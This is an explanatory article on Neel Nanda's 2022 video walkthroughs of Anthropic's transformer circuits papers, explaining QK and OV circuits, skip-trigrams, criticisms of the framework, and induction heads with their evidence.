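# Neel Nanda's YouTube walkthroughs of Anthropic's transformer circuits papers

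## The videos, the papers and what a viewer needs to know first

Neel Nanda is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms a trained neural network has learned. Between October and December 2022 he posted three long YouTube videos in which he reads through papers from the AI company Anthropic on screen and comments as he goes. He calls these videos walkthroughs. The papers are "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" and "Toy Models of Superposition". They concern the inner workings of the transformer, the network design used by nearly all language models, which are the systems that run chatbots.

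A language model learns its algorithms during training, which repeatedly adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word. The people who train it get a working system but no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is based on the hypothesis that the weights contain parts a person can understand: features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, and circuits, which are the connections that compute some features from others. In his October 2022 reading guide, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Nanda acknowledges that this is an assumption. He tells newcomers to treat the early claims as a starting point and to think about what evidence would count against them.

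Much of the early work of this sort dealt with image models, and Chris Olah led a good deal of it. At Anthropic, Olah's team turned to language models and published its results in an online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Nanda thinks highly of the framework paper, which opened the series, but he finds it long, dense and in places confusing, so he made the first walkthrough.

### Nanda's part in the papers

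Nanda helped write two of the three papers. He is second of 25 authors on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and third of 26 on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He did not co-write *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in September 2022. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled spending a year on three internships at AI safety labs before Olah offered him a job. He became roughly the fourth person on Anthropic's interpretability team.

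Nanda had left Anthropic by the time he recorded the walkthroughs. When Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2023, he was doing independent research and making teaching materials for the field. He later joined Google DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher, but took over its mechanistic interpretability team a few months later when the previous lead stepped down.

This history affects how much weight his asides deserve. He worked on the framework and induction heads papers, so he knows how the work went, but he is also judging his own work. He comes to the superposition paper as a reader, though he had recently worked with several of its authors. He attached a disclaimer to both videos about his own papers. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the post that announced the first video, he credits the paper to the whole team,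 especially Olah, Nelson Elhage and Catherine Olsson, and warns that they might disagree with any particular thing he says.

### The three walkthroughs

| Paper | Walkthrough posted | Length | Partner | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits | 14 October 2022 | 2 h 50 min | none | a read through the paper |
| In-context Learning and Induction Heads | 22 November 2022 | 1 h 3 min | Charles Frye | part of the paper |
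| Toy Models of Superposition | 27 December 2022 | 2 h 29 min | Jess Smith | mostly the high-level ideas |

The dates come from *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's index of his posts on the subject. In the same weeks he also recorded a walkthrough of "Interpretability in the Wild", a paper from outside Anthropic, with three of its authors.

The framework video is the plainest of the three. Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, recorded the video in one take without preparation and described it as a stream of consciousness that had turned into a three-hour monologue. He set out to explain the passages he considered most confusing and to say which parts of the paper deserve more attention, which waste the reader's time, and which results he thinks do or do not hold up when other people repeat the experiments. Published papers rarely contain such judgements, especially about the authors' own work.

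His main argument for the format is that it takes little effort. He could record in the evening, when he was too tired for other work, and still make something people found useful. He did not claim that it was as good as a carefully made explanation. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* he said the format was much more useful for the effort than writing papers, and that he would like to see other researchers try it. In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that the framework video, which he had uploaded without editing, was among the most popular on his channel, with about 30,000 views. That is a lot for three hours of commentary on a technical paper, although the count includes people who stopped watching early.

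Because the walkthroughs are unprepared, Nanda's remarks in them about what replicates are a researcher's recollections or hunches, and a viewer who wants to rely on one should look for the experiment behind it. His written guides are safer to quote because he had the chance to revise them.

The other two videos are conversations. Frye came from Full-Stack Deep Learning, which teaches people to build machine learning products, and he and Nanda aimed their video at viewers who had not read the induction heads paper. Nanda still expected people to get more from it if they understood transformers, and especially if they had read the framework paper. The video stops partway through the induction heads paper. Nanda labelled it "Part 1 of 2" and said a more detailed second part was in the works, but his index, which runs to July 2023, doesn't list one, though it could have gone up on the channel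 without a post. Viewers will probably have to read the rest of the paper on their own.

*A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition* is long but doesn't cover the whole paper. In it, Nanda explains that he and Smith kept mainly to the broad themes, and he offers a second part on the remaining detail if viewers ask for it. He also apologises for problems with the sound and the connection, which Smith fixed as far as he could in editing.

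Viewers who commented on the framework video liked the idea but had practical complaints. One found Nanda's mathematical annotations and diagrams hard to follow, suggested a drawing tablet or typeset formulas, and wanted links to the other papers he mentions. This viewer had the most trouble with the section on induction heads, asked for more examples there, and planned to rewatch at least parts of the video. The later video with Frye partly meets the request for more examples, since it spends its whole hour on the induction heads paper.

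The most informative comment came from a master's student in AI with a background in mathematics, who had tried the paper before with little success and was now going through it for a reading group. The student said the video helped most by showing which parts of the mathematics a reader has to understand and which can be left alone, giving tensor products as an example. Afterwards the student felt able to follow the paper's overall results. This is a single report from someone who liked the video enough to write about it. Still, papers seldom offer this kind of guidance, because their layout does little to distinguish essential derivations from optional ones.

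### Whether to watch or read first

Nanda has given different answers to this. In his October 2022 reading guide, Nanda recommended the framework video to people who prefer watching to reading, and told everyone else to look up the matching section when a passage in the paper confused them. Two months later, in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he advised newcomers to watch the framework and induction heads walkthroughs before digging too deep into the papers. (The superposition video came out two days after that guide.)

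By 2024 he had reversed the order. In the revised reading guide, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he writes of the framework video that "I hear this is best watched after reading the paper". He was passing on what viewers had told him, whereas in 2022 he had been guessing how people would use a new kind of video. The master's student's experience also fits the later advice, since the student tried the text first and failed, then used the video to sort out what had gone wrong.

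It is probably better to read the framework paper before watching its video, even if the first reading leaves gaps. The induction heads video can come before its paper, because Nanda pitched it at people who had not read the paper, and a viewer who knows the framework paper already has the necessary background. The video takes only an hour and should make the paper easier to read.

Neither order is enough without some practice. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda asks learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting on small models, and warns that it is easy to read a paper passively without understanding it. This is surely even easier with three hours of video. For vocabulary, he also wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (December 2022), which gathers terms that readers previously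 had to find across many papers.

The walkthroughs have since become a smaller part of what Nanda recommends. By September 2025 he was telling newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then start small research projects. He still pointed them to his YouTube channel for walkthroughs, talks and recordings of himself doing research. For the framework paper, though, he strongly recommended giving the text to a chatbot and having it set exercises. Unlike a recording, a chatbot can check whether the learner has understood.

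University teachers seem to teach the papers' ideas without using the videos, though the evidence is only two courses. The weekly readings for a spring 2026 course at Northeastern University (2026) include superposition and circuits but none of Nanda's walkthroughs; the teachers post videos of their own lectures. The lecturer of a 2025/26 project course at the University of Amsterdam, *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, suggested the framework paper itself to students who wanted to start early.

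### Anthropic's own videos

Nanda's walkthroughs are easy to confuse with an older set of videos on the same material. Members of Anthropic's team recorded those in 2021, while they were still working the ideas out, and released them alongside the framework paper that December. On the *Transformer Circuit Videos* page, they compare the recordings to talks on early results at a research group meeting, made to share informal thoughts with colleagues elsewhere. They warn that errors are very possible and note that the framework paper has superseded the first couple of videos. One of the researchers said at the time that the paper covered roughly the first half of the series and that a second paper would cover the rest. The induction heads paper did so three months later.

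Nanda's framework video came almost ten months after the paper and comments on the finished text. Where the video disagrees with the 2021 recordings, the paper should settle the matter. An early viewer who watched the whole 2021 playlist recommended it warmly and thought it went into more detail than the paper, so the older videos may suit someone who already knows the results and wants to see how the team was thinking before it tidied up those results.

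### How a transformer works

In the 2024 reading guide, Nanda says readers need a detailed understanding of transformers to get the most out of the framework paper, and he recommends being able to code a basic one from scratch. A viewer can follow the main ideas with less knowledge. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have used heavily, is a convenient example of a transformer.

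The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. A table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position.

Twelve blocks then update the residual stream in turn. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). The attention layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP layer works on each position separately: it expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of them, and compresses the result back to 768. Both layers add their output to what is already there.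 If $x$ is the residual stream at one position, a block does this:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP output}$$

Each layer adds its output to the vector in the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers. Researchers can therefore separate the sum into its parts and examine what each component contributed. Most explanations skip the normalising step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it.

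After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by $e$, about 2.7. To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again.

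## QK and OV circuits: where an attention head looks and what it copies

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" rearranges the algebra of a standard attention layer so that each head splits into two parts. The QK circuit determines where the head looks, and the OV circuit determines what it passes on from there. The model's computation stays the same, but the two parts are much easier to interpret than the original weights.

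### Splitting a head in two

Programmers usually join the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. This is fast, but it makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

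Here $r^1$ is the first head's result, $r^2$ is the second's, and so on. Each head therefore adds its own output to the residual stream, so a researcher can study one head without the rest of its layer.

A single head works in three steps. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a value matrix $W_V$, which in GPT-2 Small shrinks 768 numbers to 64. For each position $i$, it then takes a weighted average of the values at that position and all earlier ones. The weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1 for each $i$, make up the attention pattern. Finally, the head's output matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to 768 numbers. Together, the steps give

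$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

$A$ mixes information across positions, while $W_O W_V$ transforms every vector in the same way. The paper writes the whole operation as $A \otimes W_O W_V$, where the tensor product sign $\otimes$ means only that the left-hand matrix acts across positions and the right-hand one acts on each vector.

The attention pattern comes from two more matrices. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $W_K x_j$ at every position it can look at. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

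$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

Real models also divide the scores by a constant, which the paper leaves out. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the model only through their product, and so do $W_O$ and $W_V$. The paper therefore treats a head as two matrices, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Running a model this way would be inefficient. For one head of GPT-2 Small, $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, six times as many as $W_O$ and $W_V$ combined.

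### One layer as a sum of paths

$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ still act on residual stream vectors, which a human reader can't interpret. To connect these vectors to words, Elhage and colleagues study a drastically simplified model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. They had made much less progress on MLP layers, and they call leaving them out a major weakness of the work. Their equations also omit biases, the normalising step and, for the most part, token position.

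In such a model the residual stream starts as the token's embedding, $x_i = W_E t_i$, where $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. The heads add their outputs, and the unembedding $W_U$ turns the total into logits. Multiplying everything out gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\; t_j$$

The authors call this path expansion because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The direct path, $W_U W_E$, skips the attention layer. It uses only the current token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The remaining terms are paths through the attention heads, one for each head.

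Substituting the embeddings into the attention scores as well leaves two matrices per head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

| Circuit | Matrix | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| QK | $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$ | the attention score for earlier token A when B is the current token |
| OV | $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ | how much the logit of C rises if the head attends only to A |

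Every entry now refers to particular tokens, so a person can look one up and interpret it. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating the two circuits separately. The model is run once to record every head's attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits and the direct path fully describe that function. The thought experiment doesn't explain the recorded patterns, and the main objection to the paper's account of one-layer models concerns this omission.

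### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

When the QK entry for B and A and the OV entry for A and C are both large, they form a skip-trigram, meaning that C becomes more likely next if A appeared earlier and the current token is B. Elhage and colleagues searched the matrices for large entries and found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying heads. Many names are a single token after a space but two tokens without one, so a head at "R" may attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Other skip-trigrams encode facts about the world. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", "nes" becomes more likely because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset.

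The split between QK and OV also produces predictable mistakes. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit gives "keep" a high score when the current token is "in" or "at". The OV circuit then raises both "mind" and "bay", and it can't take the current token into account, since its only input is the token the head attends to. With invented numbers, let full attention to "keep" add 3 to the logits of both words:

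| Current token | Attention on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The current token changes the size of the boost, but "mind" and "bay" always get the same amount. After "keep … in", this head adds 2.4 to the logit for "bay", which multiplies its odds by about 11. The direct path can partly offset this error by favouring "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" has appeared. If the model had a second head, it could use a separate head for each phrase.

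Elhage and colleagues think the arrangement probably helps the model on balance, though they also call it a bug. They saw such bugs often but did not measure how much they reduced accuracy. The bugs are good evidence for the method, because the weights explain errors that would baffle someone who saw only the model's output.

### What Nanda tells readers to study

In his 2022 reading guide, Nanda picks out most of this material for close study. He wants readers to understand why the residual stream is fundamental, and how following a path from input tokens to output logits differs from trying to interpret every intermediate vector. They should also know what the QK and OV matrices are and why heads are independent. He calls attention and OV "semi-independent", which is more careful than describing them as two separate circuits. He also asks readers to work out why attention learns skip-trigrams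 easily, and why the skip-trigram bugs follow from separating where a head looks from what it does there.

Nanda tells readers to skim or skip eigenvalues and tensor products, which he says have "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper". The 2024 version of the guide gives the same advice.

The eigenvalues of the OV circuit summarise its billions of entries in a few numbers. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is, roughly, a weighted group of tokens that raises the logits of that same group, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues is probably copying. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* notes that this test is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should be copying. The diagonal of the matrix is easier to understand, because it lists how much each token raises its own logit.

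In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah writes that the paper used eigenvalues to describe many ideas that are more natural in terms of features, because in 2021 the team had no way to extract a model's features. A newcomer today loses little by skipping the eigenvalue analysis.

### The objection from softmax

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) and skip-trigrams, and say a reader can get the bigram and skip-trigram tables from the weights without running the model. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, first read this as a mathematical claim, and argues that it is false. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when it attends more to one token it attends less to the others. A skip-trigram's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the text.

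Suppose an earlier token A has a score of 2, beside a neutral token with a score of 0. A's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

Now add a third token with a score of 4:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0 + e^4} \approx 0.12$$

A's entries in the QK and OV matrices are the same in both cases, but if full attention to A adds 3 to the logit of C, A's actual contribution falls from about 2.6 to about 0.35.

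Shlegeris also constructed a task that no set of skip-trigrams can solve. There are only four possible strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the last letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps, because each one is followed by T half the time and by F the other half. Skip-trigrams simply add up, so let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be how far each letter pushes the prediction towards T, and let $q$ cover everything that comes from Q. Then the model needs

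$$a+c+q>0, \quad b+d+q>0, \quad a+d+q<0, \quad b+c+q<0$$

Adding the first two conditions makes $a+b+c+d+2q$ positive, and adding the last two makes it negative, so no choice of values works.

A one-layer model with two heads can easily solve the task. The first head gives B an enormous attention score and gives C and D a score of 0. Its OV circuit does nothing for B, raises T for C and raises F for D. When B is present, the head attends to B and contributes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to C or D and gives the right answer for strings that begin with A. The second head handles strings that begin with B in the same way, except that A gets the enormous score and the answers for C and D are reversed. Shlegeris thinks ordinary training would find this solution without much trouble.

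He suggests how the same thing might happen with real text. A head that predicts related nouns in news articles could be inactive in computer code, where it would attend to Python keywords and write nothing. Someone who read only its noun entries would expect it to be active in both. This example is hypothetical, and there is little evidence about real models. Participants in a research programme tried to check how well bigrams and skip-trigrams describe a trained one-layer model, and Shlegeris could summarise the results only as a moderately good fit.

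One of the framework paper's authors replied that the example shows skip-trigrams competing for attention, much as one protein can block another from binding. The author argued that a QK entry is still meaningful, but that it measures how strongly a skip-trigram competes, and its effect depends on what else is in the text. The author had known about the competition but hadn't realised it could produce behaviour like this, and promised a clarification. By "independent skip-trigram models" the team had meant that the heads were independent of one another, not that the skip-trigrams within a head were.

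Another commenter thought one-layer models clearly do more than skip-trigrams and gave further examples, including one about repeated tokens. If the start-of-text token scores 0 and A scores 10, a single A gets nearly all the attention and further copies make no difference. If the start-of-text token scores 5 and A scores 0, each A gets less than 1% of the attention, and their combined effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

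Shlegeris is right about the mathematics. The QK and OV matrices still describe the simplified model exactly, provided the reader also applies softmax to the whole text. But reading off individual skip-trigrams and adding them up does not work. This also weakens the paper's comparison between understanding a one-layer model and understanding the weights of a giant linear regression, because a weight in a regression has the same effect whatever the other inputs are.

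Nanda agreed with Shlegeris that the paper somewhat overclaims about interpreting tiny attention-only models, but replied that he recommends it for its way of thinking about the parts of a transformer, which he believes still stands. His 2024 guide credits "Buck" for a new caveat that the paper "somewhat overstates the degree to which we can fully and mathematically understand" such models. The 2022 guide has no such caveat, so readers who start with the early material may miss it.

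### QK and OV circuits in large models

The vocabulary-sized matrices work because the residual stream in a one-layer model starts out as only token embeddings. In a large model, dozens of layers have added to the stream before a head in a middle layer reads it. Researchers therefore replace tokens with features, which they extract with tools such as sparse autoencoders. Olah describes the OV circuit of a copying head as turning a feature that detects X into a "say X" feature, which makes the model produce X.

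Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did the same for the QK side in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose feature $m$ is active with strength $a_m$ at the current position and feature $n$ with strength $b_n$ at an earlier one. If $f_m$ and $f_n$ are the directions of these features, the attention score splits into a sum over pairs:

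$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^T W_{QK} f_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

A researcher can sort the pairs by size to see which ones made the head attend to that position. In one test, the model had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options. The heads that carried the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. When the researchers weakened that feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's choice changed.

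They also asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. These interventions are stronger evidence than the lists of feature pairs because they change what the model does.

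However, the method explains only one score at a time. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, which depends on competition between positions. They also acknowledge that they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Shlegeris's objection therefore also applies to a model that people use.

*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, questions whether a head is the right unit to study. They trained networks to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model using sparse features. When they tied each feature to a single head, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that functions are spread across heads. They also found signs that where information moves and what information moves are coupled in trained models, which is a reason to study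 the two together. QK and OV are still separate in the algebra, but training may match particular QK conditions to particular OV contents. The team described these results as preliminary.

A single head can also have several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in the same Claude model across a wide range of text. Earlier research had identified one of them as tracking line length, but it also connects the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Judging by the feature pairs, the head seemed to handle every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested the years in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

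Another head attended to the odd one out in lists of cities. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. From the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time. The QK circuit accounts for this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.17), but the head's query and key matrices map them to clearly different directions (−0.47). The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text, and the researchers believe they have explained only part of what the head does with places.

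In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead analyze the QK circuit by splitting the space where queries and keys are compared into small, interpretable subspaces. A head gives a query and key a high score when their features align within one of these subspaces. They tested the method in a simplified setting before applying it to large language models. Like the Anthropic teams, they consider the question of why a model attends to a particular token largely unsolved.

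Nobody yet knows how often large models use the kind of off switch in Shlegeris's example. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score, and they ask whether this is a fundamental part of how attention works. They have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed any such rule.

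## Induction heads: how a model continues a repeated pattern

Ordinary text often repeats itself, as when names recur, people quote one another, or programmers write nearly the same line twice. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that for 31.7% of the tokens in their training data, that token and the one before it had already appeared as a pair earlier in the passage, so the model could have predicted the token by copying. Nanda made a simpler version of the point on AXRP: a model that recognises a 30-token repeat after five tokens can predict the other 25 by copying.

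An induction head does this copying. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

### The circuit on one word

Suppose a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs". The tokeniser splits the name into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the model has just read its second "urs" and has to predict the next token.

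1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the first "ley" attends one position back and writes "urs" into the residual stream there. That position now carries two facts: its own token is "ley", and the token before it was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "urs" from the current token. It forms its key at the first "ley" from what the previous-token head wrote. Both encode "urs", so they match and the attention score is high.
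3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "ley".

The algebra of the previous section shows the same thing. If the previous-token head always attends exactly one position back, it adds $W_{OV}^{prev} W_E\, t_{j-1}$ to the residual stream at position $j$. Using that as the input to the induction head's key gives this term in the attention score:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = t_i^T \left( W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\, W_E \right) t_{j-1}$$

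The matrix in brackets is another vocabulary-sized table. In an induction head its diagonal is large, so the score is high whenever the current token $t_i$ is the same as $t_{j-1}$, the token before position $j$. The token at position $j$ doesn't appear in this term, so the head finds "ley" without using that token's identity.

In a one-layer model, no earlier layer has written to the residual stream before the head reads it, so the key at "ley" can encode "ley" and perhaps its position, but not what came before. The model could still learn the skip-trigram "ley … urs → ley", but only if the name was common enough in training. An induction head works even for names the model has never seen and for random tokens.

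### Three ways for heads to combine

Researchers call this K-composition because the induction head uses the earlier head's output to form its keys. In Q-composition, the earlier output goes into the query and changes what the head matches against the keys. In V-composition, it goes into the value and changes what information the head moves. The Dursley circuit needs only K-composition, since its query comes from the token "urs" alone and its value from "ley" alone.

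On AXRP, Nanda illustrated queries, keys and values with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". If earlier layers have computed that a city should come next, and that "Tower" refers to a famous tourist attraction in Paris, a head could use the need for a city in its query, the tourist attraction in its key, and Paris in its value. The head computes the key and value from the same position but with different matrices, so it can find a word by one property and copy another.

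Induction heads work differently in some models. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a position-based mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses Q-composition to attend to the token after that copy.

Nanda covers the circuit fairly briefly in the framework walkthrough, and he recommended a separate tutorial to a viewer who asked for more examples. He spends much more time on the circuit in the walkthrough with Frye.

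### Testing the textbook circuit

Researchers at Redwood Research checked the Dursley account with a method they call causal scrubbing. They replace the values inside the model that shouldn't matter under a given explanation with values computed from other text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, two of which looked like induction heads. They measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so lower is better. Feeding the two heads unrelated text removed their useful contribution and raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They then asked how much of that 0.053 difference each part of the standard explanation could recover.

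| Part of the head | Textbook account of its input | Difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Values | only the attended token | 90% |
| Keys | only the previous-token head, looking one token back | 79% |
| Queries | only the current token | 51% |
| All three together | | 35% |

These figures are scores rather than shares, since they can go above 100% or below zero. Even so, 35% is a poor result for an explanation of such a small model, especially because the researchers tested the explanation only after tokens where induction tends to help.

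The queries were the weakest part, and the researchers improved the account in stages. Letting the other first-layer heads contribute through their average behaviour raised the total to 62%. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token, which has much the same effect as attending to the current token itself. Allowing for this raised the total to 86%. The previous-token head was also unreliable. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it skips back from "ve" to "I". A rough rule for such cases raised the total to 89%. Another version reached 91%, but it left several first-layer heads untouched and so explained less about them.

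An induction head in this model therefore uses more context than the Dursley story suggests. That makes sense for predicting text, because a repeated "Red cat found in" (Nanda's example from AXRP) is strong evidence that the next word will repeat too, while a repeated "in" alone is weak evidence. Nanda thought the framework paper was "probably just wrong" to describe K-composition as the only kind of composition that mattered in its two-layer models, though he had not checked Redwood's results himself. He still regards the strict circuit as correct and important.

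Redwood asked some of the induction heads paper's authors, who had developed the textbook account, to guess the figure in advance, and their guesses were roughly right. The paper also mentions Q-composition and heads that match more than one token, but most people learn the short version of the account.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) explains this looser matching mathematically, proving that a two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from long and short matches. With very large attention weights, the circuit counts only exact matches of a fixed length. With smaller weights, it also gives some credit to shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did when they had too few examples of a long phrase. The proof shows what the circuit can compute, and Redwood's experiment suggests that at least one trained model does something similar.

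### From copying to in-context learning

In "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models, though they describe their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses the term "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts better as it reads more of a text. The paper measures this as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. A difference of 0.4, typical of the paper's trained models, means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, as a geometric average.

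"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by what it does. The model reads a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on memorised phrases. Any head that does this counts, whatever mechanism it uses.

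"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models over the course of training. The small ones had one to six layers, and only some had MLP layers. The full-scale ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period. The change was big enough to make a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

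"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the transition. Afterward, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys". It was worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". One would expect both changes from a model that had just learned to copy.

The paper gives six arguments and rates each one. These are its ratings for the strong claim that induction heads do most of the work:

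| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both together | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| 3. Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | no rating |
| 4. Some induction heads also do abstract tasks | no rating | plausibility |
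| 5. The known circuit could be adapted to abstract tasks | weak, mechanistic | no rating |
| 6. Large models look like small ones in the measurements | no rating | analogy |

The best evidence is Argument 3, in which the researchers removed attention heads one at a time from the small models and measured the effect. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. The researchers had no such tests for the full-scale models.

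For Argument 2 they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This "smeared key" does the previous-token head's job, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. (Nanda told AXRP that smeared-key models have no such change, but the paper reports the opposite.)

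The evidence for large models is much thinner. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could easily appear to coincide. They also suggest that models may instead learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms. Argument 4 consists of a few striking heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. One translated between English, French and German. Another picked out earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, and put about 65% of its attention in the right places. Both also passed the random-token test. These heads make the hypothesis more plausible, but a handful of them can't establish what produces most in-context learning.

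### What Nanda recommends reading

In his 2022 guide, Nanda tells readers to focus on the key concepts and Arguments 1 and 4, and to get a rough idea of the methods in the large table of model measurements. He suggests skimming or skipping nearly everything else because the paper "goes way overboard on rigour". On AXRP he called Argument 6 "kind of cheating" because, although he agrees with it, he thinks it only extends the other five and doesn't deserve its own number.

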